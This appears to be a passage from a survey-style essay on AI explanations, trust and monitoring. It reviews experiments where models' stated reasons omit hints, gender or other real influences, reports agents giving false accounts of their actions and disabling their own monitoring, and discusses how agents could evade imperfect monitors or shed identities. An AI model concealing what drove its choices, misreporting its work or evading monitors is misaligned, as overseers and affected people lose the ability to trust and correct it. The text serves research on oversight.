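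People can understand why a robot acted as it did and still not trust it. *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice* (Kox, Hennekens and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which a human or robot partner gave an explanation after an encounter with a hazard. The partner said either that it had failed to detect the threat, or that it had put the mission first and chosen the fastest route despite the risk. The error explanation repaired every aspect of trustworthiness that the researchers measured. The choice explanation repaired only the partner's perceived ability, not its benevolence or integrity. The results were similar for human and robot partners.

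The partner's justification was weak because the partner had knowingly accepted a danger for the sake of speed, and people had good reason to think less of its integrity. The result therefore doesn't show that justifications generally work less well than explanations.

Results from other experiments differ on how much a robot's account affects moral trust. In *Measuring transparency in intelligent robots*, a robot's explainability affected both trust in its performance and moral trust, while its predictability affected only trust in its performance. But *Framing Effects on Judgments of Social Robots' (Im)Moral Behaviors* found that none of the reasons a robot gave for morally ambiguous behaviour significantly changed trust, whether it appealed to its own interests, other people's interests, or what was good, logical or normal. When the robot was physically present, though, people held it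 less responsible for behaviour that concerned liberty and oppression if it appealed to what was normal.

The two results are compatible if listeners care more about whether a robot gives a reason than about which reason it gives. That would be worrying, because a bad reason would satisfy listeners nearly as well as a good one.

*Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of advice on military decisions, found that participants often questioned whether a robot adviser had any moral authority. One wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." None of the participants with a robot adviser mentioned following it blindly, and those who agreed with it gave their own reasons.

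PsyPost reports an experiment in which participants facing high-stakes scenarios attributed more moral agency to a chatbot with a competent tone, especially when it recommended a utilitarian trade-off. Zhang, one of the researchers, suggests that a warmer tone may make a chatbot seem more caring when the stakes are low. Developers can change a chatbot's tone without improving its moral judgment.

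### Trust that the action does not deserve

A persuasive explanation can make people trust an agent more than its action warrants. The results in *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice* suggest that a robot that had knowingly taken a risk could regain more trust by claiming that it had not noticed the danger. If developers trained a language model to maximise listeners' trust, they could end up rewarding this lie.

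Keeping the robot silent would be worse, because a stated reason at least gives people something to check. If the robot says it did not notice a hazard, an investigator can look at its sensor records. But the objection shows that developers should not treat a rise in trust as proof that an account is good.

Suppose that, on a scale from 0 to 100, an account raises trust from 60 to 80 when the robot acted rightly and from 40 to 60 when it acted wrongly. Listeners trust the robot more in both cases but are no better at telling right actions from wrong ones. A good account would raise trust in the right action and lower it in the wrong one. Experimenters can distinguish these two kinds of account only if they include some actions that deserve no trust, but the shopping robot behaved well in every transcript.

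Evaluators should also ask whether listeners accept the robot's reasons or only its verdict. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026) offers a way to test this. When human annotators judged an action wrong, they also chose their reasons from ten moral principles, including harm, truthfulness, keeping promises and gratitude. Listeners could do the same before and after hearing a robot's explanation. If they came to share its verdict but still gave different reasons from the robot's, something other than the reasons it gave may have persuaded them.

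### Accounts for the patient, the nurse and the person harmed

A patient deciding whether to object needs to know which fact would change the outcome. The robot might tell her that it is about to call the nurse because she has missed two doses, and that it will not call if she takes the tablet now. A necessary reason is more useful to her than one that is only sufficient, because if she removes a sufficient reason, the robot may still have another reason to call.

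To correct the robot, the nurse has to see which alternatives it considered, what counted against its choice, and which priority decided the outcome. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (2026) treats accountability as a dialogue and argues that people should be able to ask counterfactual questions as well as "why" questions. The overseer's judgment may then establish new norms for that agent or for the whole system. If the nurse thinks that two missed vitamin tablets do not justify a call, the robot's answers should show her which rule to change.

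Someone a robot has harmed may want an acknowledgement of the wrong more than a defence of the choice. In *Should Care Robots Answer?*, Kropf (2026) imagines a robot, NAO, that reveals personal information about Tom, a care home resident, while leading a group discussion there. Kropf argues that Tom is entitled to demand an explanation from the robot because its action affected his interests, even though it did not intend to harm him and cannot be blamed as a person could. Other residents may also ask for one, since they too have to trust the robot, but Tom has a stronger claim.

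Kropf suggests that NAO could say, "I'm sorry Tom," or display a message that it didn't mean to make him angry. But Tom would not learn from either response why the robot revealed his secret or whether it will do so again. Kropf accepts that current robots can be sincere only in the minimal sense that their answers reliably reflect the processes that guide their actions. An apology that omits those processes does not meet even this standard.

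A better answer would state what NAO revealed and to whom, and explain that it had wrongly classed the information as public. It would not try to justify the disclosure. Kropf warns against referring every demand for an explanation to the designers, because this would neglect the robot's own part in what happened. But Tom also needs someone who can correct the fault and make amends, so the answer would also direct him to a manager with the power to do so.

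Sometimes a full explanation would violate another person's privacy. If a resident asks a care robot why he had to wait for help, the robot should not tell him that another resident had refused her heart medicine. It can say that someone else's need was more urgent, and a nurse can check whether that was true.

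## Whether a stated reason is the real reason

The nurse can check whether another resident's need was more urgent. It is harder to find out whether that was why the robot made the first resident wait. The robot may have gone to the other room because that room was closer, and cited urgency because people accept that reason.

An explanation is faithful if it names the factors that produced the decision, and plausible if it sounds reasonable to the people who hear it. Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, give an example that is plausible but not faithful. They asked GPT-3.5 who was better qualified to be a nurse: an intelligent, compassionate 54-year-old man, or a 26-year-old woman who enjoyed helping people and was good at solving problems. Across 100 trials, the model chose the woman 74% of the time. Its explanations often cited traits, skills and age, but never gender.

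The researchers then swapped the genders and left everything else the same. If the stated reasons had been the real ones, the model would still have chosen the 26-year-old, now a man. Instead, it chose the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time. In one explanation, it now counted her age in her favour, as a sign of experience.

### Changing the facts and asking again

In this counterfactual test, the tester changes a factor that the explanation names and checks whether the choice changes. The tester also changes a factor that the explanation leaves out. If that alters the choice, the explanation should have mentioned the factor.

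Suppose an 82-year-old refuses her heart medicine, and a care agent built on a language model tells the nurse in 80 of 100 runs. The tester then changes one detail at a time:

| Change | Runs in which the agent tells the nurse | Explanations that cite this factor | Size of effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | – | – |
| Missing the dose is harmless | 75% | 95% | 0.007 |
| The patient is 45 | 30% | 0% | 0.583 |
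| The patient refuses politely, not rudely | 78% | 5% | 0.001 |

The agent cites danger in nearly every explanation, although danger barely affects its choice, and never cites age, which has a large effect. The last column gives each factor's effect as Matton and colleagues measure it, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence to compare the agent's choices before and after a change. For age, it is 0.30 × ln(0.30/0.80) + 0.70 × ln(0.70/0.20) ≈ 0.58. They define faithfulness as the correlation between each factor's effect and how often explanations cite it. A faithful agent would score close to 1, and this one scores about −0.53.

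A model's explanations can score well for faithfulness and still hide a serious fault. On 30 questions designed to tempt models into social bias, Matton and colleagues scored GPT-3.5 at 0.75 and the newer GPT-4o at only 0.56, though with wide margins of error. But GPT-3.5's explanations more often concealed bias, whereas GPT-4o's more often concealed the effect of safety training. One question described a rich man and a low-income man helping at a bake sale, and asked which was generally incompetent. Both models nearly always declined to choose and said that the evidence was ambiguous. When the researchers removed the men's wealth from the question, both models frequently picked the man who had asked for help. The evidence was still just as ambiguous, so ambiguity was not the whole reason for declining.

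The first half of the test can also reject a faithful explanation. If an agent has two reasons to call the nurse and either is enough, removing one may not change what it does, so the tester has to remove each separately and then both together.

To test whether unstated factors affect a decision, someone has to choose which ones to change. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) looked for hidden influences on seven models' decisions about hiring, loans and university admissions. It counts a factor as a hidden bias only if changing it significantly shifts the decisions and the model's written reasoning does not mention it. This criterion is lenient, since a model could list an applicant's Spanish among ten other qualifications without revealing that it changed the decision.

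### Why language models are harder to trust on this

The problem is mild for an agent that follows explicit rules, because the same rules can produce both its choice and its explanation. The shopping robot, for example, explains its purchase using the norms it applied when it chose. Its explanation can be faithful even when it rests on a false belief, as when the robot leaves the watch behind because it misread the price and gives that price as its reason. Developers can lose this advantage if they have a language model rewrite the robot's answers in friendlier words.

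A language model produces an explanation of its choice in the same way as any other text. Training favours answers that people like and does not check the explanation against the computation that led to the choice. When asked for a reason afterwards, the model can construct a plausible one from the conversation, as an onlooker could.

Many models also write out their reasoning, which researchers call a chain of thought, before they answer. Each word affects the words that follow, so this text can influence the answer. But the answer may not depend on it, and the text can leave out other things that influenced the answer.

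One way to guarantee that the stated reasoning produces the answer is to have the model translate the question into a computer program, which then calculates the answer. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, notes that this works only for tasks that can be stated formally. It also leaves the translation unexplained, and in a moral case the translation may involve most of the judgment. It would for a governor that relied on a language model to decide whether an email breached confidentiality.

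### Hints that go unmentioned

Turpin and colleagues drew attention to the problem in 2023. As Young recounts, they added misleading cues to prompts, such as attributing an answer to an authority figure or always putting the right answers to the example questions in the same position. The cues changed the models' answers but never appeared in the written reasoning.

In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested reasoning models, which learn to write long chains of thought before answering. They added six kinds of hint to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Unfaithful reasoning also tended to be longer than faithful reasoning, so length does not indicate faithfulness. When models learned through reinforcement learning to exploit hints for reward, they mentioned doing so less than 2%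 of the time. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes research in which some models denied seeing a hint that had changed their answer.

Young extended the experiment to 12 models whose weights anyone can download. Each answered 498 questions without a hint, then again with hints pointing to a wrong answer. In 10,276 cases, a model switched to the hinted answer. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, then judged whether the written reasoning acknowledged relying on the hint.

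| What the hint tells the model | Influenced answers that acknowledge it |
|---|---|
| It gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% |
| The question's data tags list this answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained this answer without authorisation | 79.4% |

The rate for individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% and was not strongly related to their size. The two hints that models acknowledged least also most resemble everyday situations on a ward, where an agent may defer to a senior doctor or stick to what it said the day before.

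These percentages depend heavily on what counts as acknowledgment. A second method, which first searched for keywords and used a panel of models for the unclear cases, gave an overall rate of 82.6% instead of 69.7%, and a rate of 97.3% instead of 53.9% for the professor hint. A model might write that a professor favours B and that it will work the problem out independently, then choose B. A keyword search would count that as acknowledging the hint, but a judge checking whether the model relied on it might not. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test, nearly twice its score in Chen's. Young suggests more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgment and changes to the model as possible reasons.

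Whether people learn that a hint influenced a model also depends on which text they read. By a rough keyword count, the models acknowledged hints in about 87.5% of their reasoning but only 28.6% of their final answers. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B did so in 93% of its reasoning and none of its answers. Young interprets this as suppression, although the answers may omit the hints because they are short. Either way, a nurse who could read the reasoning would often learn about the influence, but a patient who saw only the answer usually would not.

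*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the hint. For example, a professor's opinion that the answer is B might lead a model to look for arguments for B, and those arguments might then determine its answer. The reasoning would be a true but incomplete account. This is a fair defence of the text as a record of steps, but an overseer still needs to know what led the model to look for those arguments.

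### Supplying what the model said was missing

Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, tested the factors that models do state, which tests with hints don't cover. Small open models answered questions by choosing between short profiles, mostly of films and people. Each model then named a fact it said was missing from a profile it had rejected. About 32% of these specific complaints were wrong because the profile did contain the fact.

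When the fact really was missing, Rastogi added it and asked again. One model had rejected a film because its profile did not mention the director's death. The model switched to that film after Rastogi added a sentence about the death, but not after he added an irrelevant sentence of similar length. Across three models choosing between four options, cases where only the relevant sentence caused a switch were 3.57 times as common as cases where only the irrelevant one did.

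But the same comparison was not significant with six options or with three other models. With six options, an irrelevant sentence also changed the choice more often when Rastogi added it to the rejected profile than when he added it to a profile the model had not mentioned. Some switches therefore had nothing to do with the content of the stated reason. Tests of stated reasons also need irrelevant changes, made in the same place as the relevant ones.

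### Decisions about people

The same gap appears in decisions that affect people's lives. *Thought Branches* (2025) compared models' reasoning about the same résumés when the candidate was a Black woman and when it was a White man. It grouped the sentences in the reasoning into 16 kinds. Sentences describing the candidate as overqualified were among those that most strongly discouraged a "yes". On average across eight résumés, the presence or absence of the 16 kinds accounted for 77.5% of the effect of ethnicity and gender on the decision, although the relationship was statistically significant for only five.

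If that estimate is right, most of the bias passed through the written reasoning. "Overqualified" may then have been a real cause of a rejection, while the candidate's ethnicity or gender affected whether the model wrote it. Someone who only deleted the sentence containing that word and saw the decision change would conclude that the explanation was faithful. Swapping the candidate's identity would show that the explanation left out the influence of ethnicity or gender. However, the estimate comes from a regression, so some sentences may have accompanied a decision without causing it.

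A model's explanations of its medical answers can leave out important evidence too. In one of Matton and colleagues' questions, the model has to choose a long-term treatment for a 19-year-old who collapses at cheerleading practice, insists she is fat, and refuses fluids and meals. Her mental state on arrival had the largest effect on Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answer (0.32), but its explanations never mentioned it. They always cited her vital signs, which had much less effect (0.07). A doctor checking the explanation would have examined the wrong evidence. The model dates from 2024, and this was one of only 30 medical questions.

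*Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (Kasat, Singh and colleagues, 2026) compared the reasons and choices of 13 models in six moral dilemmas. It used Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral development, which run from avoiding punishment to following universal principles. About 86% of responses gave reasons from the top two stages. Reasons and choices were generally associated (Cramér's V was 0.61, on a scale from 0 to 1), but some models gave high-stage reasons for choices that the researchers linked to lower stages.

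Kasat and colleagues call this moral decoupling. But Kohlberg's stages classify reasons, and people can defend the same choice at different stages. Someone might refuse to steal a drug for fear of prison or out of respect for everyone's rights. So a mismatch in stage is weak evidence of incoherence. Even a match would not show that the reason caused the choice. To test that, the researchers would have had to change the facts behind the reason and ask again.

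Another test is to disrupt a model's written reasoning and see whether its decision changes. *Why2Speak* (2026) did this with models that decide whether to intervene in a conversation. Many decisions changed, but disrupting only the format of the reasoning also changed the model's behaviour, so the changes may not have been due to its content. When partial reasoning was compared with neutral filler text, the content had only a modest, though statistically reliable, effect. An agent deciding whether to interrupt a visitor who is upsetting a patient may therefore rely on its written reasons much less than a simple disruption test would suggest.

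### Reasoning the model cannot do without

Defenders of written reasoning have a good reply to the hint experiments. A hint gives the model an answer, which it can use without writing out any steps. On a hard task, the model may have to write down intermediate results because it cannot work everything out internally, and that text is much more likely to show how it reached its answer. Young cites a related argument by Baker and colleagues that written reasoning can be very useful for monitoring even if it is an imperfect record, as long as it tends to reveal dangerous behaviour.

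This is more reassuring about elaborate plans than about quick judgments. An agent that wanted to hide a mistake from the nurses for a week would have to keep track of its false entries and anticipate their questions, and it might well write some of this down. But it could take older patients less seriously without writing anything about age, and many everyday moral choices are quick judgments like this.

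Developers could test whether a model depends on its written reasoning by making it answer without writing any. If it does equally well, the written reasoning was not necessary, and there is less reason to treat it as a record of how the model decided.

Models also appear to need written reasoning for fewer tasks. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) had already warned that the opportunity to monitor chains of thought might be fragile, and asked developers to consider how their decisions would affect it. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) says that some of the most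 useful monitoring techniques could become less effective as AI develops.

### Looking inside the model

In October 2026, OpenAI reported that one of its agents had given a user a false account of what it had done, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). A log can expose a false statement about what an agent did, but it may contain nothing about why the agent did it. This is one reason researchers work on interpretability, in which they try to understand a model from its internal workings.

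Vijayaraghavan and Badea (2023), in *Minimum Levels of Interpretability for Artificial Moral Agents*, propose that the more an agent can do and the more people it affects, the better people should be able to understand it. They distinguish a separate explanation produced after a decision from a model that is itself understandable. Their minimum depends on the agent:

- An opaque agent should at least give consistent explanations, or make consistent sequences of decisions, across important groups of people.
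- A single-purpose agent should come with guarantees about its behaviour.
- A general-purpose agent should also explain the steps of its decisions as it makes them.

The requirement for opaque agents is too weak if explanations alone can satisfy it, since GPT-3.5's explanations were perfectly consistent in never mentioning gender. The requirement for general-purpose agents is more demanding, but Vijayaraghavan and Badea looked partly to chain-of-thought prompting to meet it, and the later experiments show that written steps can omit what influenced the answer. Vijayaraghavan and Badea do acknowledge that any explanation simplifies the model it describes.

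Newer tools are meant to interpret the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe the J-lens, which reads out concepts that a model represents partway through its computation. The tool averages measurements from many positions in a text, and some are noisy enough to corrupt the average. Their improved version mostly works by discarding groups of measurements that produce poor readouts. It identified the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably than the original, but Ayonrinde and Lindsey describe the results as preliminary.

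Such tools can reveal things that are not apparent from the text. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) describes research on activations which found that models settled on an answer early but kept writing reasoning as if they were still deciding.

But finding a concept inside a model does not show that the model used it. A care agent will probably represent a patient's age because it has read her record. *Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals* (2023) cites evidence that probes, small programs that detect whether a network encodes a concept, cannot reliably provide causal explanations. To learn whether the agent used age, researchers would have to apply the counterfactual test inside the model, by altering its internal representation of age and seeing whether the decision changed.

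Internal evidence is not necessarily better than an AI's words, because internal processes can be hard to read even if they are hard to fake. The argument for relying on internal evidence is that a deceptive AI can say whatever people want to hear but would find it much harder to fake its internal processes. *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI* describes abandoning the belief that interpretability was the only realistic route to highly reliable safeguards.

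Anthropic's interpretability team has become more cautious too. For years, its main aim was to understand neural networks fully by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts interact. In December 2026, Lindsey announced a shift towards work likely to help with safety within about 18 months. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, while translating its internal activity into text was turning out to be easier. Anthropic already bases some of its working monitors on such translation tools, but the team does not consider the tools reliable enough to serve as a main defence.

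Even a fairly accurate tool would raise many false alarms about a rare fault. Suppose a patient's age improperly influences 20 of a care agent's 1,000 decisions. A tool that detects 90% of these cases and wrongly flags 5% of the others will flag 18 improper decisions and 49 proper ones, so only 27% of its warnings will be right. An overseer could rerun all 67 flagged decisions with the patient's age changed and examine those where the agent chooses differently.

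## Detecting norm violations in open multi-agent systems

An overseer needs access to an agent to rerun its decisions with the patient's age changed. Suppose a care home's purchasing agent orders insulin online. It deals with pharmacies', couriers' and insurers' agents, and the home cannot rerun or inspect any of them. If a pharmacy's agent lies about the pharmacy's stock, the home's only evidence is the messages it received and whatever the courier delivered.

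This market is an open multi-agent system. Agents built and owned by different parties can join or leave it, and no single party can inspect all of their inner workings. The agents may have different goals and be subject to several authorities, such as the market's operator, a health regulator and their owners.

### Judging agents by their conduct

A model checker needs the agent's program or a model of it, which a competitor has little reason to share. A proof about the current members also doesn't cover agents that join later. Costantini (2024), in *Ensuring Trustworthy and Ethical Behaviour in Intelligent Logical Agents*, concludes that checks before deployment are insufficient for open systems and proposes that agents also check their own behaviour as they run. These self-checks help developers who want their agents to behave well, but other members cannot confirm that a rival's agent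 contains them.

In *Executable Specification of Open Multi-Agent Systems*, Artikis and Sergot call a system open if its members' internal designs are not public, the members do not necessarily share a goal, and nobody can predict their behaviour in advance. Their rules therefore refer only to what an observer could see. The rules are also executable, so a program can take a time-ordered log of events and work out what each agent was able, empowered, permitted and obliged to do at any moment.

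Being empowered is different from being permitted. In an example Artikis and Sergot take from the philosopher David Makinson, a church forbids a priest to marry a couple unless they promise to raise their children in its religion. If he marries them without the promise, the marriage is valid, but he may face a penalty.

The same distinction matters in the main example, an online market based on the NetBill payment system. At time 22, a buyer accepts a quote of 23 for a book. This creates a binding contract but also violates a norm, because the buyer cannot afford the book. At time 25, the buyer tries to give up its consumer role, which has no effect because it still owes money. It then sends a payment order for only 13, misses the deadline, and loses the role.

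The program needs the history as well as the latest message. Later in the same run, two buyers each accept a quote of 40 for some music. One replies 2 time steps after receiving the quote and gets a contract. The other replies after 14 steps, when the quote has expired, so it gets no contract.

Some of the relevant facts are visible only to certain observers. The rule about affordable purchases, for example, depends on the buyer's bank balance, which other traders may not know. A merchant who saw every message in the market could still miss a violation of this rule.

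### Runs that look the same

Bulling, Dastani and Knobbout (2013), in *Monitoring Norm Violations in Multi-Agent Systems*, give a formal account of this problem. A run, *r*, is one complete course of events, and a norm divides all possible runs into those that comply and those that don't. A monitor is a function *m* that assigns to each run the set *m*(*r*) of runs that, as far as the monitor can tell, might have happened. There are three possible verdicts:

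- If every run in *m*(*r*) breaks the norm, the monitor reports a violation.
- If every run in *m*(*r*) complies, it reports compliance.
- If *m*(*r*) contains runs of both kinds, it cannot tell.

An ideal monitor narrows the possibilities to the actual run, so *m*(*r*) = {*r*}. A weaker requirement is that *m*(*r*) always includes the actual run. A monitor that meets it never reports a violation that did not happen, because it reports a violation only when every run in the set, including the actual one, violates the norm.

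*Norm Approximation for Imperfect Monitors* (Alechina, Dastani and Logan, 2014) illustrates the problem with a speed camera. The limit on a stretch of road is 60 mph, and cars travel at 60, 70 or 80. The camera can only detect whether a car is going faster than 70.

| Car's speed | Does the car comply? | Speeds the camera leaves open | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 mph | Yes | 60 or 70 | Cannot tell |
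| 70 mph | No | 60 or 70 | Cannot tell |
| 80 mph | No | 80 | Violation |

The first two runs look identical, although only one is lawful. This camera can catch some speeding drivers, but it can never show that a driver obeyed the limit. Its evidence therefore doesn't justify an operator in treating every unflagged car as compliant.

### Combining monitors

Two monitors that cannot detect a norm violation separately can detect it together. Suppose a patient should receive a dose from either the care home's robot or a visiting nurse's robot, but not from both. Each robot's log shows only whether that robot gave the dose, so both logs are needed to establish whether the patient received exactly one.

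Bulling and colleagues combine monitors by keeping only the runs consistent with all of them, so the combined set for two monitors is *m*<sub>1</sub>(*r*) ∩ *m*<sub>2</sub>(*r*). If both robots gave the dose, the home's log is consistent with "home's robot only" and "both", while the nurse's log is consistent with "nurse's robot only" and "both". The two sets share only "both", so the combined monitor reports a violation. A single alarm that sounded when both robots gave the dose would be less useful, because it could not distinguish one dose from none.

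Bulling and colleagues show that checking whether a given combination detects every violation is PSPACE-complete, so no known method does it quickly in the worst case.

In an open system, the owners also have to share their logs, and the logs have to be accurate. If the nurse's robot gave a dose that its log omits, the combined monitor records only the dose from the home's robot and reports compliance, even though the patient has had a double dose.

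### Replacing the norm

When better monitoring is impossible or too expensive, the authority can replace the norm with one that its monitor can check. Alechina and colleagues require that every violation of the new norm also violate the old one, so that nobody is punished unfairly. For the speed camera, the best replacement is a limit of 70. The camera can enforce this perfectly, but it misses every car that travels at exactly 70.

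Alechina and colleagues' general method replaces each norm with one that is harder to violate. For an obligation, it widens what counts as fulfilment and narrows both what triggers the obligation and what counts as its deadline. For a prohibition, it narrows the forbidden acts and what triggers the ban, and widens what ends it. They prove that any other replacement that avoids false accusations misses at least as many violations.

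They also argue that agents need to know which norms are really in force to decide rationally whether to comply. But a driver who learns that the enforced limit is 70 has a reason to drive at 70. The problem is worse for norms about quality. Their example is a university that requires lecturers to return proper feedback by a deadline. Software cannot easily judge the quality of the feedback, but it can check that a message contains a grade and a minimum amount of text. An agent that writes feedback for a lecturer could pass that check with padding.

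Avoiding false accusations is a good priority for a system that imposes fines. But a care home that wants to know about every missed dose of insulin needs the opposite kind of replacement, one that flags every run that might be a violation so that a nurse can check it.

### Inferring actions that nobody saw

A monitor can sometimes infer actions it did not observe. *Norm Monitoring under Partial Action Observability* (Criado and Such, 2015) describes three robots that move between six offices. No robot may enter an office that was occupied at the start of the step, even if the occupant is leaving. Cameras cover only some of the corridors.

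| Robot | Move | On camera? | What the monitor can infer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A to B | Yes | B was empty, so the move was allowed |
| 2 | D to A | No | It went to A or E, and both were occupied |
| 3 | E to A | No | It went to A, which was occupied |

The monitor has the robots' starting positions. In the next step, a camera films robot 3 leaving A, so the robot must have gone there from E. Criado and Such call this an identified violation because the monitor can determine which forbidden action the robot took. Robot 2's violation is only a discovered violation, because the monitor can determine that the robot broke the rule but not which office it entered.

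The inference about robot 2 depends on the assumption that every robot moves at every step. If robot 2 could have waited in D, it might have done nothing wrong. The evidence against robot 3 doesn't depend on this assumption, because the camera shows that robot 3 had reached A.

Robot 2 also had no permitted move. Criado and Such point out that such cases can reveal a badly designed norm, though an agent may also have put itself in that position. A monitor that reported only the violation would omit the lack of a permitted move, which matters a great deal to whether anyone should blame the robot.

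A monitor that used only observed moves detected 32% of violations in simulations with up to 10 offices and 5 robots, and cameras on 40% of the corridors. An exhaustive search for the unobserved moves raised this to 68%. The search takes too long for large systems, so Criado and Such also tested a faster approximation. With up to 500 offices and 250 robots, the approximation identified 40% of violations and discovered another 12%, while the monitor that used only observed moves detected 31%.

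These robots chose their moves at random. Agents that wanted to break the rule and knew where the cameras were would use corridors without them, so the detection rates could be much lower in a market whose members could gain from breaking the rules.

### When violations are rare

This kind of inference produces no false accusations as long as its assumptions hold, but many real monitors do produce them. A noisy camera can record something that never happened, and a language model that checks messages for deception will sometimes classify an honest one as deceptive. The monitor then rules out the run that actually occurred.

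Suppose 20 of the 1,000 agents in a market violate a norm, and the monitor has the same error rates as the tool used to check for age bias in a care agent's decisions, so it catches 90% of violators and wrongly flags 5% of the other agents. Again, only 18 of the 67 flagged agents are violators, but here the other 49 are innocent agents whose owners may lose business.

The share of correct flags depends heavily on how common violations are:

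| Violators among 1,000 agents | Violators flagged | Innocent agents flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 180 | 40 | 82% |
| 20 | 18 | 49 | 27% |
| 2 | 1.8 | 49.9 | 3% |

As a market deters violations, its monitor's flags therefore become less trustworthy. If the market began with 200 violators and automatically expelled every flagged agent, most expulsions would be fair at first, but most would be unfair once only 20 violators were left.

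A second check helps. If it has the same error rates as the first monitor and makes mistakes independently of it, about 16 violators and 2 or 3 innocent agents will fail both, so about 87% of those agents will be violators. But the mistakes may not be independent, because a pharmacy's agent that writes in unusual legal language might confuse two language models in the same way. Asking the pharmacy for its stock records would be a better second check, because they would be a different kind of evidence.

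### Conflicting authorities

Even a perfect monitor needs a specification of which norms apply. For example, a regulator may require anyone who buys insulin to name the patient, while a care home forbids its agent to give patients' names to outsiders. If the agent buys insulin, it violates the home's norm by naming the patient or the regulator's norm by not doing so. The regulator's monitor and the home's monitor can therefore both be correct while reaching opposite verdicts on the same purchase.

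A useful report would therefore include the violated norm, the authority behind it, and whether the agent could have complied with both norms. In this case the agent could have bought nothing, but that might have endangered the patient. A simple count of violations would not distinguish this agent from one that had broken a rule for profit.

The software that found the clash between the home robot's smoke alarm and its owner's refusal of help had all the rules in one place. In an open system, authorities write their rules separately, and an agent may be the first to encounter a conflict between them. Artikis and Sergot consider a related problem, where one agent holds two roles with conflicting permissions and obligations. They suggest setting the entry conditions so that no agent can qualify for both roles at once. This works when one authority assigns the roles, but neither the regulator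 nor the care home can stop the purchasing agent from answering to the other.

Some differences between rules are harmless. For example, a NetBill merchant's designer may forbid it to sell below cost, although the market permits any price. The merchant can obey both rules by selling at cost or above. If it sells below cost, it breaks its designer's rule but not the market's, so the market's monitor has no violation to report.

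### Terms that need interpretation

Codes of conduct often require honesty or confidentiality without defining what these mean in a particular case. *A Logic-based Multi-agent System for Ethical Monitoring and Evaluation of Dialogues* (Dyoub, Letteri and colleagues, 2021) presents a prototype that checks the answers of customer service agents, whether human or artificial, against a company's code. Under one of its rules, an answer is unethical if it uses a sensitive slogan that is not relevant.

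In one example, a customer asks about a product's features, and the agent replies with the slogan that the product is environmentally friendly. The monitor has no information about whether the slogan is relevant, so it treats the slogan as irrelevant and flags the answer. If someone adds the fact that the slogan is relevant, the monitor withdraws the flag.

This default reverses Alechina and colleagues' policy of flagging only violations that are certain. It also gives a questionable result here, since environmental friendliness may well be one of the features the customer asked about. A company might accept such flags as prompts to review its own staff, but they would be a poor basis for penalising someone else's agent.

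When the prototype has no rule for a case, a human expert labels the answer as ethical or unethical, and a learning program turns the label into a general rule. Dyoub and colleagues tested this on only a few examples. In an open market, the choice of expert would also matter, because one person's reading of "honest" would become the standard for agents from companies that never agreed to it.

### Who acted for whom

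Boissier, Bonnet and colleagues (2017), in *Models for ethical autonomous agents*, describe a psychological model of blame in which people first detect a violation, then establish that a particular agent caused it, and then consider whether the agent intended it. It can be difficult to establish which agent caused a violation when language-model agents interact online.

*Agentic Communication Networks* (2026) points out that several agents may share one device and that one agent may use several devices. An agent may also act for a person, a company or another agent, and pass part of its task to another. Suppose a care home's manager tells her agent to reorder insulin. Her agent hires a second agent to find a seller, which hires a third to negotiate. The third agent falsely tells a pharmacy that a patient will die without a discount, and the pharmacy sees only that agent's message.

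*Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* (2025) proposes attaching a verifiable identity to every request and transaction, so that investigators can trace a long chain of delegation back to whoever started it. In this case the chain leads to the manager, who asked for insulin but did not ask any agent to lie. To find out where the lie came from, an investigator also needs to know what each agent told the next one to do. *Agentic Communication Networks* calls for ways to represent the authority behind an action as well as the identity of the agent that performs it.

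*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) separates three things that such a system could provide:

- Identity binding links an agent or its actions to a legal person, such as a human or a company.
- Certification gives assurance about an agent's behaviour and properties.
- An agent ID holds information about one particular agent, including its certificates.

If an agent is bound to the person who controls it, its internet phone calls could carry that person's identity, which would help to trace a scam. The paper notes that binding can be useful even if that person is not fully responsible. For example, if an employee's agent does harm, the company and the managers who review the agent's actions may share the responsibility.

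Identifying the model is not enough to identify the agent that runs it. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) calls a model's hash, a short code calculated from its weights, a partial identifier because agents that run the same model can share it. If 300 agents in the market run the same model, including the one that lied to the pharmacy, banning the hash would also remove the other 299. That could still be the right response if the fault lies in the model. If the lie came from one owner's instructions, the ban would punish agents that had no part in it and let the owner return with a different model.

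Many agents may have no reliable identity. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) explains that a commercial platform can issue credentials to its own agents but has no incentive to issue them to agents it does not control. People who run agents on their own computers have no comparable issuer, and in an open environment there may be no authority with the standing to act as one. An agent can then break a rule and appear to be a different agent in its next deal.

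This also distorts the records of honest agents. With a false-alarm rate of 5%, an honest agent that the market checks once a week will collect two or three flags a year on average. A dishonest agent that changes its name after every flag will always have a clean record, so a market that preferred agents without flags would favour it.

Requiring a deposit from new members would make changing names more expensive, although it would also keep out some honest newcomers. Verified identities would let the market recognise returning agents, but they can reveal private information. If a purchasing agent's identity were tied to a particular patient, an order for insulin would disclose her diabetes to everyone who could read the record.

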